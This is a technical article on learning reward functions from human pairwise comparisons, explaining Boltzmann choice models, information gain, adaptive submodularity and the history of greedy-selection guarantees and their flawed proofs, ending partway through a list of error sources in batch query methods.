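# Why greedy selection guarantees break for learning rewards from human comparisons

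## Learning a reward from comparisons and choosing the next question

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their choices between examples of behaviour. The system shows two behaviours, the person picks one, and an algorithm adjusts its estimate of a reward function, which gives every behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes better. A robot or a language model can then train on the estimate. Roboticists use the method to teach robot arms and simulated cars to move, and language-model developers use it when they pay annotators to choose between two replies to the same prompt.

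Human answers are slow and cost money, so it matters which questions the system asks. Systems usually choose greedily, asking the question that looks best now without planning for later ones. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that greedy selection does nearly as well as the best possible plan for a certain class of problems. Whether reward learning belongs to that class depends on how people answer and on what the system counts as progress, so both need exact definitions.

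### Why compare at all

An engineer could ask for a demonstration instead. *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues) notes that many people cannot demonstrate some tasks, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints. Demonstrations can also mislead when they are easy to give. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

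People find it hard to say what number a lane change deserves. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) assumes that they cannot reliably assign a reward to a robot's trajectory. The best evidence that people are unreliable at scoring in general comes from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), which reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 subjects in each. Subjects were randomly assigned either to type in numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or to see the same items in pairs and pick the larger. The researchers then turned the typed numbers into orderings and counted the mistakes. For city distances, 46% of the orderings from typed numbers were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks; the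 median subject took 84 seconds to compare the distances and 305 seconds to estimate them.

This is a slightly odd result, because anyone who has scores can sort them, and so scores ought to contain every comparison and more. The argument fails because people evidently don't compare two things by privately scoring each and subtracting. The advantage was modest, though, in the two tasks that asked for taste and so come closest to reward learning. For advertising taglines the figures were 31% and 29%, and for the relevance of image-search results 27% and 22%. (Neither task has a right answer, so here the researchers counted how often subjects disagreed with each other.)

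Researchers still debate whether comparisons work better than ratings. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) write that most published findings favor comparisons, and they know of one paper that argues the opposite. They also note that judging two long texts or videos at once can be hard, and they describe a setting where a mix of ratings and comparisons beats either alone on the same budget. Comparisons are a sensible default for reward learning, but each one provides very little information, and the rest of this section deals with the consequences.

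### A car with an unknown preferred speed

In an example adapted from Bıyık and colleagues, a car has to merge into traffic. The passenger prefers a particular merging speed between 20 and 30 mph, but the car's software has no information about this preference.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. Here, it is a few seconds of the car's positions and speeds, together with its steering and throttle commands. *Features* are numbers that summarise a trajectory, such as the car's speed or its smallest distance to another car. The *reward weights*, written w, set how much each feature counts, and the reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features. In the standard setup, the engineer supplies the features and the system learns only the weights.

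For the merging car, let x be the merging speed measured from 25 mph in steps of 5 mph, so that 20 mph is x = −1 and 30 mph is x = 1. Let the reward be

R = w·x − x²/2

The features are x and −x²/2. The weight on −x²/2 is known to be 1, so the only unknown is w, the weight on x. The reward is highest at x = w, so a passenger with w = 1 likes 30 mph best, one with w = 0 likes 25 mph, and one with w = −1 likes 20 mph. A weighted sum can therefore express "about this fast" as well as "the faster the better", if the engineer picks suitable features.

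A *comparison query* shows the passenger two trajectories and asks which is better. The answer depends on the *utility difference*, the reward of one option minus the reward of the other. The difference between merging at 30 mph and at 20 mph is 2w, because the squared terms cancel. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that pairwise data can reveal only differences. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory, for example, would not change any answer.

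### One answer, one update

People are not perfectly consistent, so the system needs a model of how they choose. The usual one is the *Boltzmann choice model*, which for two options coincides with the Bradley-Terry model from statistics:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When two options have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better option's chance rises to 88% when the utility difference is 2, and to more than 99% when it is 5. Under this model, mistakes are common when the options are close in utility and become rare as the difference grows.

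Suppose the software allows for only two kinds of passenger, w = 1 and w = −1, and gives each a prior probability of 1/2. It offers a choice between 30 mph and 20 mph, and the passenger picks 30. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that that kind of passenger would pick 30, then rescales the products to add up to one.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of answering "30 mph" | Product | Posterior |
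|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (likes 30 mph) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| w = −1 (likes 20 mph) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The *posterior*, the distribution over reward weights after the answers so far, now gives the fast driver much more probability than the slow driver. If the passenger gives the same answer again, the slow driver's probability falls to about 2%, but if the passenger says 20 next time, both candidates return to 50%. Neither probability ever reaches exactly zero, because the Boltzmann model gives every answer some chance under every w. If the passenger never erred, a single answer would have eliminated one candidate.

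The same formula works for much bigger models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and added up its predicted reward over clips one to two seconds long. They also assumed that 10% of answers are random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is obviously better. This caps the probability of any answer at 95%. A more basic worry is that the formula may not suit trajectories, which vary continuously. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for choices among discrete, distinct options.

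### What a question is worth

A demonstration comes with an action at every time step. A comparison, as Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, puts it, only tells the robot that some trajectories are better than others. Information theory makes "very little" precise. The *entropy* of a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. In the example the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits after the first answer, whichever answer the passenger gives. The *information gain* of a query is the expected drop in entropy, here 0.47 bits.

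Information gain also equals the entropy of the answer, as the software predicts it, minus the entropy that would remain if the software knew w. Before asking, the software rates "30" and "20" as equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing w would still leave 0.53 bits, because the passenger's answers are noisy, so the gain is again 0.47 bits. A two-option answer carries at most one bit of information because its entropy cannot exceed one bit.

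Locating a preferred speed to within 0.1 mph on a 10 mph range means picking one of a hundred intervals. Since each answer gives at most one bit, this takes at least seven questions, even if the passenger never errs. Learning ten independent weights to the same precision takes at least 67. People do err, and many questions yield much less than a bit, so more are needed in practice. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons on each of their simulated robotics tasks, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison.

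Poorly chosen questions greatly increase the number needed. Bıyık and colleagues imagine software that asks whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. If the passenger never makes errors and their favourite speed is uniformly distributed, this question is ideal because the answer halves the range and provides one full bit of information. Under the Boltzmann model, the utility difference is 0.04w, so even a passenger with w = 1 picks the faster option only 51% of the time. With the two candidates above, the answer provides only about 0.0003 bits. The best question therefore depends on the assumed model of the person.

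Choosing questions this way, based on the current posterior, is called *active* learning, and it can greatly improve the learned reward. In a user study with a tabletop robot task, *CRED* (2026) found a median correlation between the learned and intended rewards of 0.97 for a new active method, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two baselines. But Christiano and colleagues found that a crude rule, sending people the pairs on which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differed most, made performance worse in some tasks.

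### Greedy choice and the best plan

Ideally the system would choose a whole plan in advance. A plan, or *policy*, specifies the first question and then the next question after each possible sequence of answers, which forms a branching tree. If the system asks ten two-option questions, the tree has 1,023 positions to fill. With 100 candidate questions and repeats allowed, there are 10²⁰⁴⁶ different plans.

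Bıyık and colleagues, citing a 2012 paper by Ailon, note that finding the best adaptive sequence of queries is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Golovin and Krause prove that, for adaptive planning in general, no efficient algorithm can find even a decent approximation to the best plan without some special structure, under standard complexity assumptions. Their proof uses a kind of treasure hunt in which groups of clues jointly encode the treasure's location. A clue can be useless by itself but essential in combination with others, so a planner that judges clues one at a time can't tell which to collect.

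*Greedy selection* avoids the tree by choosing one question at a time. At each step it computes the expected gain of every candidate question, given the answers so far, and asks the one with the highest gain. Ten rounds with 100 candidates take 1,000 such calculations. The rule adapts to past answers, since each one changes the posterior and therefore the gains, but it doesn't plan ahead. It will pass over a question with a lower gain now even if the answer would make the next question much more informative.

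### The 63% guarantee

Greedy selection fails on treasure hunts because their clues gain value from each other. Where items only ever lose value as others accumulate, it does provably well, and the classic result concerns sets that someone picks in advance, with no answers arriving along the way. Let f(A) be the value of a set A. The function f is *submodular* if, whenever A is contained in B and e lies outside B,

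f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

In words, an item adds at least as much value to a small collection as to a larger one that includes the small one. The function is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers the value.

Coverage is the standard example. Suppose an engineer can keep two of three recorded test drives and wants them to cover six traffic situations. One drive covers situations 1 to 3, another covers 4 to 6, and a long one covers 2 to 5. A greedy engineer takes the long drive first because it covers the most situations, four. Either of the other drives then adds only one more, for a total of five, although the two shorter drives together would have covered all six.

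Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) showed in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that k greedy picks achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best set of k items if f is monotone and submodular and the empty set has value zero.

Suppose there is a gap in value between the greedy set so far and the best k-item set. By monotonicity, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap. By diminishing returns, those items together add no more than the sum of what each would add alone, so at least one of them must close 1/k of the gap or more. The greedy pick is at least as good as that item. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or 37%. For the engineer with two picks, the guarantee is 75%, and the greedy pair reached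 83%. By the same reasoning, extra picks raise the guarantee, and 2k greedy picks reach at least 86% of the value of the best k.

Golovin and Krause cite a proof by Uriel Feige that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 63% for all such problems unless P = NP. In 2010, they proved that the 63% guarantee also holds for plans that react to answers, if the expected gains satisfy a corresponding condition called adaptive submodularity.

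A guarantee of this kind means that greedy questioning will achieve, on average over the prior, at least a stated fraction of what the best plan with the same number of questions would achieve, as measured by an objective the system's designer chose. How useful this is depends on the objective. If a 63% guarantee held for information gain, and the best ten-question plan would remove 5 bits of uncertainty about the passenger's speed, that plan would narrow a 10 mph range to 0.3 mph. Greedy questioning could remove only 3.2 bits, leaving a range of 1.1 mph, and still meet the guarantee. If the objective rewards something other than knowledge of w, even achieving 100% of the best plan's value may leave the car merging at the wrong speed.

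## 2010 to 2015: the greedy guarantee and what noise does to it

The 63% proof for sets compares how much an item adds to a small collection with how much it adds to a larger one. For a questioning plan, the comparison must also account for the answers so far, because they affect how much the next question is worth. Golovin and Krause supplied a comparison that does this, and much of the later trouble in reward learning comes from one inequality in it.

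### Gains that depend on the answers so far

Imagine a complete answer sheet φ that lists the answer a person would give to every available query. The sheet exists before questioning starts, but the system has only a prior distribution over possible sheets, and each query uncovers one line. Let ψ stand for the lines uncovered so far, A for the queries they answer, and f(A, φ) for the value of having asked A when φ is the true sheet. The expected gain of another query q is

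Δ(q | ψ) = E[ f(A ∪ {q}, φ) − f(A, φ) | φ agrees with ψ ]

The function f is *adaptive monotone* if this gain is never negative. It is *adaptive submodular* if

Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ, perhaps with others, and does not yet include an answer to q. In words, further answers never raise the expected gain of a question. The inequality has to hold after every sequence of answers that has positive probability, including very unlikely ones. It also depends on the prior, so the same f can satisfy it under one prior and violate it under another.

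Ordinary diminishing returns do not imply adaptive submodularity. In a counterexample from Golovin and Krause, the value f of a set of questions is the number of "yes" answers, and the person says either yes to everything or no to everything, with equal probability. If the answers are fixed, the values of the questions add up, so f is submodular. Each question has an expected gain of 1/2 before the first answer, but after a single yes, every remaining question has an expected gain of 1.

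### From diminishing gains to a guarantee

Let greedy(L) be the average value of L greedy questions, and best(k) the average value of the best plan with k questions, both averaged over the prior. If f is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, then for every L and k

greedy(L) ≥ (1 − e^(−L/k)) · best(k)

When greedy selection asks as many questions as the best plan (L = k), it reaches at least 63% of that plan's value. With three times as many questions, it reaches at least 95%.

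The proof follows the one for sets. Suppose we have asked some questions under the greedy plan and received the answers ψ, and we then run the whole best plan. By monotonicity, the two together are worth at least as much on average as the best plan alone. This step relies on the fixed answer sheet, since the best plan's questions must get the same answers as if we had run it first.

Each question in the best plan is now asked after ψ, and possibly after further answers. By adaptive submodularity, it adds no more than it would have added immediately after ψ, which is at most what the greedy question adds. The plan's k questions together therefore add at most k times the greedy gain. So the next greedy question closes, on average, at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best plan, and the gap shrinks as it does for sets.

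By the same inequality, k more questions can add at most the sum of the k largest one-step gains, whatever the answers so far. Golovin and Krause found this bound tighter than the general 63% guarantee in their sensor-selection experiments. A program can also safely skip any query whose old gain is below the current best, but only because the inequality guarantees that gains never rise. Skipping these queries made greedy selection 3.5 to 7 times as fast on temperature data from 46 sensors and 30 to 38 times as fast on data from 357 traffic sensors.

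### Ruling out hypotheses

Suppose a system has a finite list of candidate reward functions, or hypotheses, and the person never makes mistakes. Each hypothesis then predicts one answer to every query, and the person's answer rules out every hypothesis that predicted a different one. *Generalised binary search* greedily picks the query that will rule out the most prior probability on average.

For a query with two options, let a be the total prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that predict the first option, and b the total for the second. The first answer has probability a/(a + b) and rules out b. The second has probability b/(a + b) and rules out a. The expected gain is therefore

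2ab / (a + b)

A hypothesis stays ruled out once an answer eliminates it, so a and b never increase as answers arrive. The derivative of the gain with respect to a is 2b²/(a + b)², which is never negative, and the derivative with respect to b is never negative either. The gain therefore cannot rise as answers arrive, so ruled-out probability is adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause prove this for any number of possible answers.

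The 63% guarantee therefore applies, but it is weak here. Ten balanced questions identify one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. A plan that ruled out only 63% as much probability would still meet the guarantee, yet it would leave 377 hypotheses, more than the 256 left after two balanced questions. The number of questions needed to reach a single hypothesis is a more useful measure.

### The bound on the number of questions

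For that quantity, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give the following bound:

average questions, binary search ≤ (ln(1/p_min) + 1) × average questions, best plan

Here p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. The logarithm arises, roughly, because the probability still to be ruled out starts near 1 and has to fall below p_min, and e^(−L/k) drops below p_min once L exceeds k·ln(1/p_min). Some such factor is unavoidable, because it is NP-hard to guarantee one that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

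A single very unlikely hypothesis inflates the bound. If one has a prior probability of one in a million, the factor is 14.8 even if there are few hypotheses. Golovin and Krause adopt a remedy from earlier work by Kosaraju and colleagues, which runs the search on an altered prior that raises every tiny probability to about 1/|H|², where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The factor then depends on |H|. This remedy doesn't help in a continuous space, where p_min has no positive value.

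The proof turned out to have a hole. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, exhibit it with five equally likely hypotheses and three tests. The proof fixes a target value and finds, for each hypothesis, the last point in the tree of questions where the expected value is still below the target. It assumes that these stopping points divide the hypotheses into groups that do not overlap. In the example the target is 23/25. One answer to the first test leaves hypotheses 1, 2 and 3, with an expected value of 17/25. The next test separates hypothesis 2, whose value jumps to 1, from hypotheses 1 and 3, which reach only 22/25. Hypothesis 2 therefore stops at the group {1, 2, 3} and the others stop at {1, 3}. The proof counts hypotheses 1 and 3 twice, and its chain of inequalities breaks. (The 63% result does not use this step.)

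Golovin and Krause responded in the same year with a revision that squared the whole factor. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) returned to a single logarithm, but of the number of hypotheses times the number of available queries. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) removed the dependence on the number of queries. It proved a factor of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)), where Q is the value at which questioning stops and η is the smallest amount by which an unfinished plan can fall short of Q. For equally likely hypotheses this becomes 4(1 + ln(|H| − 1)). Golovin and Krause handle unequal priors with a different objective, which the 2022 theorem does not cover.

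Harris and Nagarajan showed in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) that no proof could establish the original factor for adaptive submodular objectives in general. Their smallest counterexample amounts to four hidden coins, each with a 28% chance of heads. One test succeeds if coin 1 or coin 2 shows heads, a second if coin 3 or coin 4 does, and a third if coin 1 or coin 3 does. Each of these tests costs 1, and a fourth test, which always succeeds, costs 3.6. The aim is to get one success at the lowest cost.

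The best plan tries the first two tests and then runs the certain one, at an average cost of 2.50. The three lower-cost tests have equal gains at the start, so a greedy plan may begin with the third, which overlaps both of the others. If that test fails, the plan still runs the other two, and the average cost is 2.88. Slightly different costs would break the tie in favor of this worse order. The goal is a single success, so Q/η is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Both the original factor and its square would therefore make greedy selection optimal here, but its average cost is 15% higher than the best plan's. A computer search found a larger example in which it is 30% higher.

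The proof of the exact factor, ln(1/p_min) + 1, no longer holds, but the guarantee for identifying a hypothesis is still logarithmic. The coin problem does not contradict this because it is not an identification problem. Golovin and Krause credit older, direct analyses of binary search by Kosaraju and colleagues and by Dasgupta with factors of order ln(1/p_min).

Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses and 100 available queries, and that enough of the queries are balanced for some plan to average 6.72 questions, the fewest possible with yes/no questions.

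| Source of the bound | Greedy selection averages at most | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Golovin and colleagues, 2010 | 38 questions | proof failed |
| Golovin and Krause, 2017 revision | 210 questions | general theorem false, but true at this size because the 2022 bound is tighter |
| *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, 2019 | 72 questions | proved |
| Al-Thani and colleagues, 2022 | 150 questions | proved |

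Even a careless plan needs at most 99 questions if each one rules something out, so the limits of 150 and 210 are uninformative at this size. Actual performance is much better than any of the four limits. Al-Thani and colleagues ran greedy selection on a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. They filled in unknown entries at random and removed duplicates, which left about 400 toxins in each of five versions. Greedy selection needed about 8.7 questions on average to identify a toxin, within 0.03% of the theoretical minimum. When they kept only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, it stayed within 4% of the minimum.

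### Information gain can rise

Reward-learning systems often maximise information gain instead of ruled-out probability, and information gain is not adaptive submodular, even without noise. Suppose a passenger cares about only one thing: comfort (prior probability 0.9), speed (0.05) or fuel (0.05). One query compares a ride that saves fuel with one that is faster and smoother, so only a passenger who cares about fuel picks the first. The answer is nearly certain in advance, so the query gains only 0.29 bits.

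A second query singles out the comfort-minded passenger in the same way. One time in ten, its answer rules out comfort. Speed and fuel are then equally likely, so the fuel query yields a full bit of information.

Ruled-out probability behaves as the theorem requires. By the formula above, the gain of the fuel query falls from 0.095 to 0.05. The two measures differ because ruled-out probability stays on the scale of the original prior, while entropy depends on the posterior after Bayes' rule has rescaled it to add up to one. After a surprising answer, this rescaling gives large probabilities to hypotheses that had small ones.

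Information gain does fall on average. After the comfort query, the fuel query gives 1 bit with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1 bits, down from 0.29. But the greedy proof needs the inequality to hold after every sequence of answers, not just on average.

Information gain still inherits a guarantee, because it picks the same queries as binary search. Let p be the current probability of a yes to a noiseless yes/no query. The information gain is then the entropy of the answer, and the ruled-out probability is proportional to 2p(1 − p). Both are largest at p = 1/2 and fall off symmetrically, so both rank queries by how close p is to 1/2. Every bound on the number of queries for binary search therefore also holds for information gain. This does not imply that greedy selection collects 63% of the bits that the best plan would.

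Golovin and colleagues state this equivalence for noiseless tests in general, but it holds only when tests have equal costs and two possible answers. For example, a query with two equally likely answers rules out 0.50 of the probability on average and gains 1 bit of information. A query with four answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, rules out slightly less probability, 0.48, but gains more information, 1.36 bits. A system that shows people four trajectories at a time would therefore need a separate argument.

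### What the theorem assumes

Human comparisons strain each of the assumptions behind these results:

- There is a finite list of hypotheses. The bounds on the number of questions depend on this directly, through p_min or |H|.
- There is a finite set of queries, from which the system can pick a best one.
- The answer sheet stays the same throughout. Golovin and Krause note that their framework does not directly cover problems in which choosing an item changes the underlying state, as a tiring question might.
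- The prior is correct. If the system's prior for every answer sheet lies between c and d times the true one, then for a fixed objective the 63% becomes 1 − e^(−c/d). With errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, that is 22%. If the system gives zero probability to something that can happen, c is zero and nothing remains of the guarantee.
- The system finds the best query, or nearly. If it always finds one with at least half the best gain, the 63% falls to 39%. If it instead misses the best gain by at most a fixed amount ε at each step, the guarantee loses at most ε per question.

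A correct prior over answer sheets is a strong requirement, because it must include a correct model of how the person answers. The person can still make mistakes, as long as the answer sheet includes them.

### Noise as extra hypotheses

Golovin, Krause and Ray turn noisy problems into noiseless ones. In their simplest case there are N yes/no tests, and exactly one answer will be wrong, with each test equally likely to produce it. They replace each hypothesis with N copies, one for each possible location of the error, and divide its prior probability equally among them. Each copy predicts every answer exactly, including the wrong one. The copies of one hypothesis form a *class*, and the system needs to find only which class is right, not which copy.

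Binary search ignores classes, so it can use far more queries than necessary. Suppose there are 100 equally likely copies and 100 queries, and copy i answers yes to query i and no to all the others. Copies 1 to 99 form one class, like people who share a preference but each say yes by mistake to one unpredictable question. Copy 100 forms the other class, with a different preference. Query 100 identifies the right class, so the best plan is to ask only that query.

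For binary search, however, every query singles out one of the hundred copies and has the same gain, 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. It may ask the queries in numerical order until it gets a yes. That takes about 50 questions on average, and in general about n/2 times the optimum for n copies. Nearly all of these questions serve to locate the slip. Breaking ties at random would still take about 34 questions on average. If copy 100 is slightly less likely than the others, query 100 has the smallest gain, so binary search asks it last.

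The obvious repair is to measure information gain about the class alone. In this example it works at once, since query 100 has the highest gain. Golovin, Krause and Ray constructed a different family of problems in which it fails. Swapped answer buttons make their construction concrete. Suppose a person has one of 1,024 possible preferences, numbered in binary, and the two buttons on the screen are swapped with probability 1/2. That makes 2,048 copies, two for each preference. The system can choose from three kinds of question:

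- A control question with an obvious answer reveals whether the buttons are swapped.
- Ten comparisons each reveal one binary digit of the preference's number, or the opposite digit if the buttons are swapped.
- Spoken questions of the form "is it preference number 37?" do not involve the buttons.

The best plan is to ask the control question and then the ten comparisons, 11 questions in all. The control question has zero information gain about the preference, although its answer makes the comparisons informative. Each comparison also has zero gain while the state of the buttons is unknown, because the answer is equally likely to go either way whatever the preference. A spoken question gains about 0.01 bits, so the greedy rule selects spoken questions, testing one preference after another, and needs about 512 on average. For n copies, the ratio of the greedy rule's average to the optimum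 is of order n/log n. Any greedy rule that uses only the probabilities of the classes fails in the same way, including rules that maximise the expected improvement in the final decision.

Golovin, Krause and Ray fix this with an objective they call edge cutting. They draw an edge between every two copies in different classes and weight it by the product of the copies' prior probabilities. An answer cuts an edge when it rules out at least one end, and the greedy rule picks the query with the largest expected weight of newly cut edges. In the 100-copy example there are 99 edges, all leading to copy 100. Query 100 cuts all of them, while any other query cuts about two on average. With the swapped buttons, the control question cuts three quarters of the edges at the start. This objective is adaptive submodular, and the paper derives a limit of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the best plan's expected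 number of queries, where p_min is now the probability of the rarest copy. The derivation relies on the theorem whose proof failed. But the objective depends only on answers already seen and has the same maximum for every copy, so it meets the conditions of a theorem by Al-Thani and colleagues, which gives a limit of 4(2 ln(1/p_min) + 1).

The examples above are worst cases, but Golovin, Krause and Ray also ran a small test that closely resembles reward learning. Simulated people chose between pairs of lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars, and the system had to work out which of four economic theories of choice described them. The answers had realistic noise, following the Boltzmann choice model. Over 1,000 simulated people, binary search did significantly worse than random questions, despite its guarantee for noiseless answers. Greedy information gain did better than random questions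 even though it has no guarantee under noise, and a fast approximation of edge cutting did better still. When the parameters within each theory also varied, information gain was marginally ahead.

### Persistent noise and separability

Noise is *persistent* when the answer to each question, right or wrong, is fixed in advance, so repeating the question adds no information. With fresh noise, each repetition has its own chance of going wrong. If a person errs 12% of the time and the noise is fresh, asking three times and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to about 4%. Golovin and Krause credit Nowak (2009) with guarantees for binary search under fresh noise.

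People plausibly make both kinds of error. A slip of the finger is fresh noise, but someone who misjudges the distance between two cars in a video will probably misjudge it again. In the merging example, the software treated a second "30 mph" as new evidence and cut the slow driver's probability from 12% to 2%. If the first answer was, or could have been, a persistent error, repeating the question should have left the probability at 12%.

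Edge cutting has a finite bound under persistent noise, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose each of 100 queries has an independent 12% chance of a persistent error. Every hypothesis then has 2¹⁰⁰ copies, the rarest of which has a probability of at most 0.12¹⁰⁰, so the factor 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 exceeds 400 even though there are only 100 queries. Tracking that many copies is also impractical, so the lottery experiment used an approximation. In such problems even a full set of answers may not identify the hypothesis, so Golovin, Krause and Ray instead aim to identify the decision the system would make after asking every query. The system stops when no further answers could change that decision, and a class becomes all the full sets of answers that lead to the same decision.

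*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) returns to plain information gain and studies when greedy selection is good enough under persistent noise. This depends on a *separability* condition on the noise channel, the random process that turns the correct answer into the recorded one. Outcomes are separable if different correct answers lead to clearly different frequencies of recorded answers. With a 12% error rate, A is recorded 88% of the time when the correct answer is A and 12% of the time when it is B. With the swapped buttons, both figures are 50%, so a comparison taken alone is worthless.

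The paper proves that, for some problems, greedily maximizing information gain is close to the best plan when the noise leaves outcomes separable. It also gives examples in which this condition is necessary, because the greedy rule fails to select informative tests when separability is too small. A system could meet the condition by asking only questions with a clear answer, but under the Boltzmann model, separability approaches zero as the rewards of the two options get closer.

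## 2017 and 2018: carrying the guarantee to continuous rewards and trajectories

The 2010 guarantee requires a finite list of hypotheses and a finite list of questions. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues applied greedy questioning to a problem that has neither. The reward weights could lie anywhere in a continuous space, and the software composed its own trajectories, subject to the car's physics and with other moving cars in the scene. In simulated driving, their method approached the desired reward faster than both a method that did not choose its questions actively and one that did not synthesise them. The researchers then tested it with people. They also gave a bound on the number of questions it would need.

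### Volume removal

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate the method before building on it. They confine the weight vector w to a ball of radius 1, because doubling every weight leaves the person's ranking of trajectories unchanged. (Under the Boltzmann model doubling the weights does make the person more consistent, so the ball also caps how reliable the person can be.)

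The software spreads a total mass of 1 over this ball. After each answer, it multiplies the mass at every w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, without rescaling the result. The total shrinks, and the amount lost is the *volume removed*. In the merging example, the two products were 0.44 and 0.06, which add up to 0.50, so the first answer removed half the volume. If the person never errs, every multiplier is 0 or 1, and the volume removed is the probability that binary search would rule out. Leaving out the rescaling also avoids the step that let information gain rise after a surprising answer.

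For each candidate question the software computes the share of the remaining volume that each answer would remove, and it asks the question for which the smaller share is largest:

maximise min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

Here P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks option A, and E averages over the current posterior. Under the Boltzmann model the two shares add up to 1. If they are p and 1 − p, the expected removal is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, and so is the smaller share. Guarding against the less helpful answer and maximising the average therefore lead to the same question, one whose two answers seem equally likely. (A question that shows the same trajectory twice also fits that description, as Bıyık and colleagues later pointed out.)

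The software cannot compute these averages exactly, so it estimates them from 1,000 sampled weight vectors. It draws the samples with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time in regions of higher probability and adjusts its step size along the way. To speed up the sampling, the researchers replace the Boltzmann probability with min(1, exp(U)), where U is the utility of the option the person chose minus the utility of the other option.

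| U | Boltzmann probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Both functions are *log-concave* in w, meaning their logarithms never curve upwards. Products of log-concave functions are also log-concave, so the probability mass over the ball never splits into separate peaks where the walk could get stuck, no matter how many answers are collected.

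The replacement is always between one and two times the Boltzmann probability, and the discrepancy compounds with each answer. For example, a weight vector of all zeros, which describes a person who is indifferent to everything, loses half its mass with every answer under the Boltzmann model, so after 15 answers it keeps one part in 32,768. Under the replacement it never loses any. This matters less if the user needs only the direction of w, which is what Bıyık and Sadigh measure. The replacement also changes how questions score. Two identical trajectories have U = 0 for every w, so they remove half the volume under the Boltzmann formula and none under the replacement.

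As Bıyık and Sadigh quote the 2017 bound, greedy questioning removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. This is the 2010 formula with ε = e^(−L/k). The bound compares two strategies and doesn't give the number of questions needed to learn the right weights, although the 2017 paper's abstract describes the result as a bound on the number of iterations "required to converge". *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes it more exactly, as bounded sub-optimality in the volume removed.

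### Ten questions at a time

The 2017 method is slow to generate questions. Bıyık and Sadigh found that it took an average of 79 seconds to produce each driving question and 189 seconds to produce each question about a simulated swimming robot. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to answer a question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* reports that participants in a later user study complained about the wait.

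Bıyık and Sadigh's remedy is to prepare questions in batches of ten. They generate a pool of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories once, score every pair by the volume objective, and choose ten questions before seeing any of the ten answers. The simplest way is to take the ten with the highest scores, but these tend to be near-copies of each other. Three alternatives start from the 200 best and spread the choice out:

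- *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central question of each.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same, using only questions on the outer edge of the set.
- *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar questions, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

These methods took 3.8 to 5.7 seconds per question, depending on the task. At those speeds, 150 driving questions take about 14 minutes of computing, compared with 3.3 hours for the 2017 method.

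The accompanying theorem guarantees that top-ten selection and successive elimination remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy after b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. The proof relies on both methods always keeping the pool's highest-scoring question. Even if the other nine contribute nothing, each batch removes at least as much volume as one step of the 2017 method. Medoid selection may discard the top question, so the proof does not cover it. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) later reused the theorem, under the same assumptions, for another way of diversifying a batch.

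Those assumptions set aside four errors:

- the error from sampling the trajectories instead of searching all of them;
- the error from replacing the Boltzmann probability with the simpler formula;
- the error from sampling weight vectors;
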